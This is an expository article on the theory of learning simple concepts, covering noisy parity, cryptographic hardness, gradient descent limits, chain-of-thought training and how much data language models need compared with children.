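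However, Gaussian elimination stops working because it adds equations together, and a sum is wrong whenever it includes an odd number of wrong labels. A sum of 50 examples is correct only 50.3% of the time.

For 100-bit inputs, the learner can get around this by solving one set of examples after another and testing each solution on fresh examples, since about one in 170 sets of 100 examples has no wrong labels. For 1,000-bit inputs, this approach is hopeless because only about one in 2 × 10²² sets of 1,000 examples has no wrong labels.

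Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. In its standard form, any number of positions may count. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that makes random choices, has a constant chance of finding the hidden positions as the inputs get longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

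The best known algorithm for the standard problem comes from Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman. It collects a huge number of examples, finds pairs that agree on a block of positions, and adds each pair so that the block cancels out. Clearing many positions with each addition limits how much noise builds up. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports that the algorithm takes 2^O(n/log n) steps for inputs of n bits, which is only slightly better than exponential. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem stays hard even when only about 1/√n of the labels are wrong, which is about 3% for 1,000-bit inputs.

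Knowing that only a few positions count makes the problem easier. With ten hidden positions, a learner can find the right candidate by scoring all 17 trillion, since the right one agrees with about 95% of the labels and the others with about half. But the computation needed rises steeply with the number of hidden positions, k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) cites a best method that takes n^(ck) steps, with c below 1. The conjecture is that no method can do fundamentally better, however many examples it gets.

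### Simple rules that no efficient learner can predict

Cryptography provides simple rules that can't be learned efficiently even when every label is correct. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the secret key can compute it quickly, but nobody without the key can efficiently tell it apart from a function whose outputs were chosen at random.

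Their construction starts with a generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. The user puts the key into the generator and keeps the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The user then puts that half back into the generator, uses the next input bit to choose a half again, and repeats this for each remaining input bit. The answer is the first bit of the last half kept.

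This concept is simple because its description consists of only the 128-bit key and a fixed program that can be public. The Occam bound gives about 9,300 examples for 99% accuracy, and about 140 should identify the key, since a wrong key matches each label only half the time. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

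A faster learner would have to break the cryptography. If a program could learn to predict such a function with 60% accuracy, we could use it to check whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random. We would give the program some examples of the function and then test it on 1,000 new inputs. It would get about 600 right if the function were pseudorandom, but only about 500 if it were truly random, because the earlier answers would give no information about the new ones. Chance would typically move either number by only about 16, so we could tell the two kinds of function apart, which the cryptography is supposed to prevent. The same argument works for accuracies closer to 50%, with more test inputs.

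Michael Kearns and Valiant extended the result to more ordinary kinds of rules, including Boolean formulas, finite automata and threshold circuits. Goldberg and colleagues describe threshold circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, there are fairly small neural networks whose behaviour no efficient method can learn from examples, whatever form the learned rule takes.

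It follows that no efficient method can learn every simple concept. This limit applies equally to people, current language models and any future AI, so it can't by itself show that language models learn badly.

### Using more examples to save computation

Some rules fall between noise-free parity, which is easy to learn with enough examples, and pseudorandom functions, which stay hard even with more. An efficient learner can learn these rules only by using many more examples than are needed in principle.

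Suppose an unknown rule takes n bits and outputs "yes" if at least one of k conditions holds, where each condition requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0. Finding such a rule that fits the data is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can always do it. The usual fast method instead looks for a rule in a larger class. Decatur and colleagues explain that the number of examples then grows with n^k instead of k × n. For 100 bits and three conditions, n^k is a million and k × n is 300. Nobody has proved that a fast learner needs the extra examples, so someone might still find a fast method that needs fewer.

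Decatur and colleagues therefore built rules for which they could prove the gap, assuming that pseudorandom functions exist. Each rule uses a pseudorandom function to compute the answers on most inputs, and the answers on the rest contain that function's key in coded form. Suppose, in a simplified version, that one input in 1,000 reveals a randomly chosen bit of a 128-bit key. An efficient learner has to see every bit, which takes about 700 revealing inputs, or 700,000 examples in all. A learner with unlimited computation needs only about 140 examples in all, because it can try every key. By changing how they hid the key, Decatur and colleagues could make the ratio between these two totals grow as any chosen power of the input length.

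They also built rules for which wrong labels greatly widen the gap. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a learner with unlimited computation needs only a constant factor more examples, but for an efficient learner that factor can grow with the length of the input. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives a trade-off between examples and computation without relying on cryptography.

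Given these results, a model that needs a thousand times the Occam number of examples isn't necessarily badly designed, since every computationally efficient learner may need that many. To show that it is badly designed, a critic has to point to a method that learns the same rule from fewer examples with a practical amount of computation.

### Prediction and the floor on loss

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) extends the argument to models that predict text. The paper connects Kolmogorov complexity, cryptography and machine learning, and appeared in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online research archive.

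Fortnow starts from the idea that the best explanation of some data is a short and accurate probability model, one that minimizes the sum of its length and its excess loss on the data. If a developer fixes the number of weights, the length is roughly fixed too, and pretraining then reduces the loss.

Fortnow then asks how well such a model can predict the output of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator turns a fresh 128-bit seed into each 1,000-bit string. A predictor with unlimited computation could reach an average loss of about 128 bits per string, since the seed determines the whole string. Fortnow proves that any efficient model that does at least as well as tossing coins must be practically identical to tossing coins. Its loss is therefore about 1,000 bits per string, 872 more than that of the unlimited predictor.

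The proof again turns a good predictor into a way of breaking the generator. The models Fortnow considers can quickly calculate the probability they give to any string. If a model gave the generator's strings noticeably higher probabilities than truly random ones, anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. So the model must treat both kinds alike, and it can then match coin tossing on the generator's strings only by giving nearly all strings the same probability.

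This matters for the floor E in the scaling laws, which is supposed to be the loss of a perfect predictor. A curve fitted to the losses of real models can't separate text that is truly unpredictable from text whose pattern is too hard to find. Encrypted strings on web pages have such hidden patterns, but ordinary prose probably contains very few of them.

Fortnow ends with a puzzle about training a model on scrambled messages, each followed by the original, where every message uses the same secret key. A model with the 128-bit key in its weights could calculate every original from its scrambled version, and the key would take up almost no space among billions of weights. But if training could find those weights efficiently, it would break the cipher. A small, fast and nearly perfect model can therefore exist even though no efficient training method will find it.

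### What is proved and what is assumed

The Occam bound, the VC lower bound, Solomonoff's limit and the counts for clean parity are all theorems. It is also a theorem that a good learner could be used to break a pseudorandom function, but nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist.

They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard. A proof that any one-way function exists would also prove that P differs from NP, which remains an open problem. According to benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, there are basically no problems that anyone has proved to be hard in the way cryptography requires.

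The hardness of learning parity with noise is a less secure assumption than the existence of some one-way function, because assumptions about particular problems can fail. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced a new algorithm for a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, the algorithm opens a theoretical route to breaking two forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the result. Much lattice cryptography relies on a relative of learning parity with noise that uses remainders modulo a number larger than two.

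The general conclusion doesn't depend on any one problem being hard. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function, so an efficient learner for every simple rule would mean that every candidate one-way function can be inverted efficiently. Goldberg and colleagues show that even a much weaker learner would rule out one-way functions. It would only have to do slightly better than chance, on average, on rules and inputs generated by fast programs.

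Conversely, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) found that a single general method could efficiently solve many learning tasks in "Pessiland", a hypothetical world in which hard problems are common but one-way functions don't exist. If AI researchers found a way to reverse every candidate one-way function, much of the theoretical case against efficient learning would disappear, and the encryption that protects banking would no longer be secure.

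### Helpful examples

Most of these hardness results assume that nobody chose the examples to help the learner. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi studied an easier case in *Learning simple concepts under simple distributions* (1991). Their learner has to succeed only when the inputs it labels come from a simple distribution, a class that includes all the standard distributions in statistics. It trains on examples from the universal distribution, where a string's probability roughly halves for every extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity. Simple objects therefore have high probability and complex or random ones have low probability, as Vitányi and Li explain in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

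Simple inputs can make a hard rule easy to learn. In the 100-bit parity puzzle, the answer for a string with exactly one 1 is "yes" if the 1 is in a position that counts and "no" if it isn't. Such a string is easy to describe, so it would come up far more often than a typical string of random bits. A learner that had seen all 100 of these strings could read off the rule without any search. If some labels were wrong, it could take the majority label over several examples of each string, provided the errors were independent.

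No one can draw examples exactly from the universal distribution, because no one can compute it, but teachers and textbook authors do something similar when they begin with the easiest cases. Simple inputs don't help with pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random even on inputs the learner chooses.

Worked steps can help as much as simple inputs. If each example of a parity also shows the running total as the hidden positions are added one at a time, each change in the total gives information about a single position instead of all ten. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives a fast algorithm that finds the hidden positions from noisy steps of this kind, even when the examples come from an enormous number of sources that work through the positions differently. The same problem is thought to be hard when the examples show only the final answers.

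## Which simple concepts can networks trained by gradient descent learn efficiently?

Language models learn by gradient descent, not by trying every program or solving equations. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the weights, each based on an average over examples. Some simple concepts have almost no effect on those averages, so gradient descent needs far more examples and computation than the theoretical minimum to learn them. Other concepts that look just as complicated are easy because a network can learn their parts one at a time.

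### Learning from averages

For each example, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It averages these gradients over a batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with another batch.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns defined a learner that works in much the same way. His statistical query learner chooses a function of the input and the answer, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all possible examples, accurate to within some tolerance. For example, it can estimate how often the answer is "yes" when bit 7 is 1. It never receives an individual example. Such learners handle wrong labels well because a few errors hardly change an average.

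Each number in an averaged gradient is also the average of some function of the input and the answer. One step of gradient descent therefore resembles a set of statistical queries, one for each weight.

### Why parities are hard to learn from averages

In the sparse parity puzzle, the answer is "yes" if the hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. If we write 0 as +1, 1 as −1, "yes" as −1 and "no" as +1, the answer is the product of the bits in the hidden positions.

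Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1 and 2. Multiplying the guessed answer by the true one cancels bits 1 and 2 and leaves bit 3, which averages zero over random inputs. The guess is therefore right half the time, the same as a guess with no correct positions, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it has found two of the three.

Cleverer queries don't help much. For any query, the squares of its correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1. At a tolerance of 0.001, at most a million parities can therefore change the average by more than the tolerance. The same answer is accurate enough for all the other candidates, so each query eliminates at most a million. With 20 hidden positions out of 1,000, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ candidates, so the learner may need more than 10³⁵ queries. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem in about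 a second, but it has to combine individual examples, which a statistical query learner never sees.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, applied this reasoning directly to gradients. Suppose the rule comes at random from a set of |H| uncorrelated rules. They proved that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the average gradient from one rule to another is at most

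G² / |H|,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For inputs of d bits there are 2^d parities. At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden rule is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. At d = 100 it is less than a million-billionth. The bound applies to every network design, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer large enough to represent any of the parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

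The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits count toward the parity. If the rule is always the parity of all the bits, there is only one possible rule, and a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn it.

### How gradient descent can escape the limit

The variance bound applies to the gradient averaged over all possible examples, whereas real training uses batches. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon point out that the 2017 paper therefore didn't prove that ordinary batch training can't learn parities. A learner with the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on random inputs, because those gradients contain information about individual examples. They also show that gradient descent with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a specially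 designed network.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how this depends on batch size and rounding. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision to which the computer rounds each number in the gradient. They proved two results for inputs of n bits:

- If b is less than 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any learner that uses individual examples.
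- If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

With ρ = 1/1,024, the first result covers batches of fewer than 128 examples. For 100-bit inputs, the second covers batches well above about five million examples. Neither result covers batch sizes in between.

Precision matters because rounding can erase the effect of a single example. In a batch of 100, one example can change the average by up to a hundredth, which is still visible after rounding to the nearest thousandth. In a batch of ten million, the change is so small that rounding removes it. This is relevant because developers often train with only a few bits of precision.

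The network in the first result is contrived. Its designer builds a circuit for an existing algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, into the network and its starting weights, and training mainly supplies that circuit with examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights is unlikely to find the same algorithm. Even the contrived network can't learn pseudorandom functions, because it can learn only what an efficient algorithm could learn.

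### What ordinary networks manage

Standard neural networks can learn parities that depend on only a few input bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with parities that depended on two, three or four of those bits. Every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 training steps in at least 5 of 25 random starts, for at least one of four step sizes. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16.

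The number of steps grew roughly as n^(ck), where n is the total number of positions, k is the number of hidden ones, and c is a small constant. That is close to the best a statistical query learner can do, but training still uses far more examples than are needed to identify the hidden positions. With four hidden positions out of 30, there are 27,405 possible sets, and 25 random examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right one. A network that takes 100,000 steps with 32 new examples per step sees 3.2 million.

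The early gradients already contained a weak signal of the hidden positions. The networks were not searching for the answer at random. If they had been, a few of the million runs in one experiment should have found it almost immediately, but none did.

The calculation is easiest for a single artificial neuron whose weights all start out equal. With 31 bits and four hidden positions, the average gradient is about 0.0025 for the weights at hidden positions and 0.0003 for the rest, so over many steps the weights at hidden positions grow larger than the others. With 101 bits and ten hidden positions, the average gradient at the hidden positions falls to about 0.00000005. Distinguishing it from sampling noise would take at least hundreds of trillions of examples, although about 55 are enough to determine the rule.

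Accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the relevant weights had been growing throughout. A flat accuracy curve on a single task is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning.

The team found that on larger puzzles, the number of steps rose faster than the formula fitted to small puzzles implied. But networks could learn from a much smaller set of examples if they trained on it repeatedly. They first memorised the answers and only later began to get new inputs right. So some of the waste in examples comes from using each one only once.

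### A staircase concept

A concept is much easier to learn if part of it already predicts part of the answer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two rules that depend on the same four hidden positions among d:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Each z is +1 or −1. If the four bits are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the first rule gives +1 and the second gives 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The second rule is far easier to learn, even though it looks more complicated.

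Suppose d is 100. Under the second rule, z₁ is the only single bit that correlates with the answer, so the network finds it first. Once it has z₁, it can detect that the product z₁z₂ also correlates with the answer, and it then finds z₃ and z₄ in the same way. A search that tested one new bit at a time like this would check at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 possibilities. Under the first rule, no set of one, two or three bits correlates with the answer, so the search would have to check up to 3.9 million sets of four.

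The paper calls the size of the largest jump the "leap". This is the most new positions that any one term adds when the terms of the rule are in the order that keeps this number smallest. The staircase has a leap of 1, and the single product has a leap of 4. For a leap of L, the predicted number of training steps is roughly d^(L−1), or d if L is 1. With 100 bits (d = 100), that is about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Adding one intermediate term, z₁z₂, to the product would reduce the leap to 2.

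The general formula is a conjecture, and it allows for rare exceptions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified training procedure. *The merged-staircase property*, a 2022 paper on learning sparse functions, had earlier characterised the rules that two-layer networks can learn in a number of steps proportional to d. In an experiment with 300 artificial neurons and 100-bit inputs, the loss for a rule whose terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 positions stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops, as the theory predicts.

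### Parity in transformers

Transformers have an additional difficulty with the parity of all the bits, even though they don't have to find which bits matter. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this to parity's high sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped individually, averaged over all inputs. For 100-bit inputs, sensitivity is 1 for the rule "copy the first bit", about 8 for "are most of the bits ones?" and 100 for parity.

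A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If it spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about a thousandth, but that small change has to reverse the answer when the network computes parity. The network can amplify the difference, but this also amplifies small errors in its weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will substantially change its answers. The right weights are therefore isolated, and gradient descent rarely finds them. Parities of a few fixed positions don't cause this problem because they have low sensitivity, meaning that few bits affect the answer.

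Training can also find a rule that works only on familiar inputs. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity and tested them on strings of unfamiliar lengths. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy on the training strings but only 56% on the new lengths. They also tried penalising weights that take many bits to describe, in the spirit of the Occam bound. A solution they built by hand took about 870 bits and was right every time. Training from random weights with the same penalty ended at 2.8 million bits and 60% accuracy. The penalty favoured the simple rule, but gradient descent didn't find it.

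Results about what random weights compute need more caution. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute parity, or even the parity of a few fixed positions, once inputs are long enough. By the same theory, random weights also fail to copy the first bit of a long input, yet transformers learn that task reliably at moderate lengths. Such a theorem describes the weights before training, so it can't show what a transformer will learn.

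*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns rules such as averaging the tokens at certain fixed positions. Its excess loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and unlimited data.

### The globality barrier

Parity is an artificial task, but following a chain of facts can be hard for a similar reason. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a list of links between 2n points. The links formed either one ring or two separate rings of n points each, and the model had to decide whether two marked points were connected.

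Any n − 1 links look statistically the same in both cases, so a model has to combine at least n of them to learn anything about the answer. The paper calls this number the task's globality, defined more precisely as the smallest number of tokens that, together with a count of how often each token appears, gives useful information about the answer.

A transformer with 10 million weights failed at n = 7, where the puzzle has 14 points, and at every larger n tested. It was trained for 100,000 steps with 512 new examples each, or about 51 million examples in total. Larger models, with 25 million and 85 million weights, also needed much more training as n grew. On random graphs, by contrast, a transformer soon got more than 80% right, apparently by using shortcuts such as counting the links at each marked point.

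Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task only if its globality stays constant as inputs get longer. They proved that training fails on a version with three rings. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradients averaged over all possible examples.

### How real language models differ

Most of these theorems concern networks with one or two layers, random inputs and no pretraining, but large language models have many layers and learn from text, which is far from random. In text, parts of a pattern usually predict something on their own, so many concepts may be closer to the staircase than to the single product. A document may also explain a rule outright.

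Pretraining matters for the same reason. If a network had already learned z₁z₂z₃, it would need to find only one more position to learn the four-bit product. A pretrained model starts with many such parts, so the relevant leap is from what it has already learned to the new concept. The theorems for networks that start with random weights can't be used to measure that leap, so they don't establish how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn it.

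According to this research, concepts that combine many features, none of which helps on its own, should stay hard to learn even for a pretrained model. Learning such a concept from averages alone takes a great many examples. The most effective remedy studied is to give the model information about the intermediate steps.

### Training on the steps

Worked steps make parity easier for gradient descent, as they do for other learners. Suppose the answer is the parity of eight positions out of 100, and the training text gives the parity of each of four pairs of those positions, then of two groups of four, and finally of all eight. Each new value depends on two earlier ones, so the network only has to find each pair among 4,950 possible pairs, instead of finding all eight positions at once among 186 billion possible sets.

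Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity from intermediate steps in a single weight update. This requires "teacher forcing", in which the model receives the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. If it has to continue from its own steps, it can still learn efficiently with extra data for checking them. Without training on the steps, any gradient method of limited precision needs many updates. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) finds that training on the steps exponentially reduces the number of examples needed to learn parity when each new token depends on exactly one earlier token.

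The model may need the written steps only during training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer learns parities in which a fixed share of the n positions count. Training gradually removes the written steps until the model gives the answer without them. The transformer needs one more layer and one more stage of training each time the number of positions that count doubles, so it needs six of each for 64 such positions. Each stage takes slightly more than n² examples. No standard iterative learner could learn these parities from final answers alone with a number of examples and queries that grows only as a power of n.

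Abbe, Bengio and their colleagues extended their negative theorem to models that can write intermediate text but are not trained on what to write. In their experiments, models succeeded when the training text contained useful steps. The format of those steps also mattered. When each step depended only on the previous state, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle parities of 50 to 55 bits.

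### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers often have no worked steps to train on, so they use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this training can teach a model to reason step by step, but only if the training problems include enough easy ones.

In the task, the model receives the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and a starting point on one of them. It can write down any number of points before it names the end of a chain, and it earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. Guessing between the two ends is right half the time.

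A simplified calculation shows why easy problems matter. Suppose that at each step the model moves forward with probability p, and otherwise is equally likely to end on either chain. If the end is s steps away, the model earns the reward with probability ½ + ½pˢ. The last column shows the effect of a small increase in p.

| Steps to the end | Chance of reward at p = 60% | Chance of reward at p = 61% |
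|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 50.30% | 50.36% |
| 20 | 50.0018% | 50.0025% |

On the shortest problems, the improvement raises the reward by half a percentage point. On 20-step problems, detecting any difference would take billions of attempts. A model trained only on long problems therefore gets almost no information about whether moving forward helps, even though it is right half the time.

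Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if a fixed share of problems start close to the end of the chain, training time grows only as n². The model then learns to follow the chain directly, which also works on problems longer than those it trained on. But if every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, even an exponentially long training run leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The proof covers a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear attention, and it assumes the model is already slightly more likely to move forward than back.

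They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with about 3 billion weights. Each problem was a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. After reinforcement learning on only the hardest problems, it solved 52.9% of new problems of that difficulty. After training on a mixture of all 15 levels of difficulty, it solved 96.2%. After training on a mixture of only the ten easiest levels, it still solved 91.6% of the hardest problems.

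Training without easy problems failed less severely than in the theorem, since the pretrained model still solved about half the problems. But the mixture of difficulties mattered a great deal, and training on only very easy problems didn't work either. Developers can readily generate equations at every level of difficulty, but in a new area of research, people may not yet know which versions of a problem are easy.

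## How much more data do language models need than people?

Researchers often compare how much language models and people read or hear, because the theorems about small networks don't establish how many examples a real language model needs. By age 20, a person has heard or read a few hundred million words, while a large language model is trained on more than ten trillion.

### Counting the words

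Estimates of how many words children hear differ by a factor of more than two. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 13,000 words a day, while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older figure of 30,000. At those rates, a 13-year-old has heard 62 million or 142 million words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a central figure of 100 million for that age, with a range of 50 to 200 million. For younger children, *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million words by age three, and *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the upper limit at 30 to 40 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words by college age.

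The figures for models are less certain. Moonshot's detailed technical report on Kimi K3 omits the number of training tokens, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Epoch AI says the largest training sets hold tens of trillions of words and that language model training sets are growing 3.7-fold a year. The table below uses the largest K2-Horizon model, whose 15.1 trillion tokens come to 11.6 trillion words at about 1.3 tokens per word.

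| Age | Words a person has met | Words K2-Horizon read for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10–40 million | 290,000–1,160,000 |
| 5 | about 50 million | 230,000 |
| 13 | 50–200 million | 58,000–230,000 |
| about 20 | 350 million | 33,000 |

A ratio of about 100,000 is therefore reasonable for a 13-year-old. But it compares how much data each learner received, not how much each needed to reach the same level. K2-Horizon was also trained on computer code and scientific papers, and no 13-year-old has learned everything that it has.

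### What a model learns from a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge makes the comparison fairer by giving models about as many words as a child gets. Since 2023, entrants have competed to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. The organisers hope to find more efficient training methods and to understand how children learn language from so few words.

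The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score around 90%, and the combined answers of a group score 96%.

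Those results are much better than the ratio of 100,000 would suggest. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that two open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, scored 74% and 81% after training on about 300 billion tokens. The best BabyLM model matched Pythia-410M with roughly 23,000 times fewer words, though it was trained on them several times and used a method designed for small datasets. Most of a large model's training text evidently isn't needed to learn ordinary grammar.

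Language models have more trouble with harder grammar, such as forming questions. To turn "the boy who is talking is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" would give "is the boy who talking is happy?", a kind of mistake that children very rarely make. *How poor is the stimulus?* trained networks on 8.5 million words from transcripts of speech to children, and the networks' questions fit a rule based on word order better than one based on sentence structure. Bazin and colleagues report that newer models trained on either 10 million or 50 million words still do little better than chance on forming questions. Most children have mastered adult-like syntax by five, after about 50 million words.

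Models trained on a child-sized amount of text are also poor at keeping track of events. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list ten leading entries in the 10-million-word contest as of 8 September 2026. These entries scored 17 to 29% on a test of where objects are after someone has moved them. The 2025 version of that test offered five choices, so guessing would score 20%. On a test of physical common sense, they scored 36 to 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. The leading entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that does research on its own.

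Progress on the larger contest has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry trained on 100 million words beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on grammar but fell well short of people on broader language understanding. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the new leaderboard was 80.75% as of May 2026. That is lower than the 86% from 2024, probably in part because the organisers have since limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

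Wilcox et al. (2025) conclude that models can learn robust grammar from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in a humanlike way. That seems right for common constructions, but models still lag behind people on the rarer ones that linguists argue about.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Every sentence uses grammar, but a particular fact may appear only a few times in trillions of words. In 2023 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When the team removed relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, it did worse on the affected questions, which shows that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

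Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li controlled the number of exposures by training models on biographies of invented people. In 2024 they reported that a model could store about two bits of knowledge per weight if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit if each appeared 100 times. These figures measure how much a model can store, not the smallest number of exposures needed to learn a single fact, which may be far lower.

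Their earlier experiments showed that varied wording matters too. When each biography appeared in only one form, a model could recite it but correctly answered only about one in ten questions about people who weren't in its question-answering practice. When the training data included five rewordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, a model answered more than nine in ten correctly.

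A model may also learn a fact in only one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. When the team trained models on invented facts of the form "this person composed that piece", the models did no better than chance at naming the composer of a given piece. People have a mild version of this problem. For example, they find it hard to say the alphabet backwards, but someone who learns who composed a piece can normally name either the piece or the composer when given the other.

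Later work suggests that these weaknesses depend heavily on how developers present the facts. In 2025 Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that models learning invented biographies hardly improve at recalling individual facts for a long stretch at first, while they build the internal connections that let them look up a fact by a person's name. The stretch was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Some of the training needed to learn the first facts therefore goes into learning how to store facts at all.

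Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models often handled reversals well when the facts were in the prompt, even if they failed after training on the same facts. Having a model write out what the facts implied and adding that text to the training data removed much of the difference. Yang and colleagues found in 2026 that repeating a passage taught a model to use context in a different way than restating it did. A model that needs 1,000 identical copies of a fact may need far fewer if the wording varies, and a developer can have another model write the variations.

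### People learning simple concepts

Laboratory experiments measure more directly how people learn rules. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman showed people objects that varied in three or four ways, such as size, shape and colour, and asked them to learn which objects belonged to a group. People did worse on groups whose shortest logical description was longer.

The concept "large" mentions one feature once. "Large or red but not both" takes four mentions if the only connecting words are "and", "or" and "not", because it has to be written as "large and not red, or red and not large". The parity of three features takes ten mentions, and people find it much harder. People therefore prefer simple concepts, as an efficient learner should, but they struggle with parity much as neural networks do.

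In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how well people and neural networks learn from a single example. They showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 that someone else had drawn. People were wrong 4.5% of the time. The best neural network in the comparison was wrong 8% of the time, and a more standard one was wrong 13.5% of the time.

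The researchers also wrote a program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes, and its error rate was only 3.3%. It had learned from 30 other alphabets how people typically form strokes. So a program could also learn from one example, but it needed suitable building blocks. The human subjects had such building blocks too, having written by hand since childhood.

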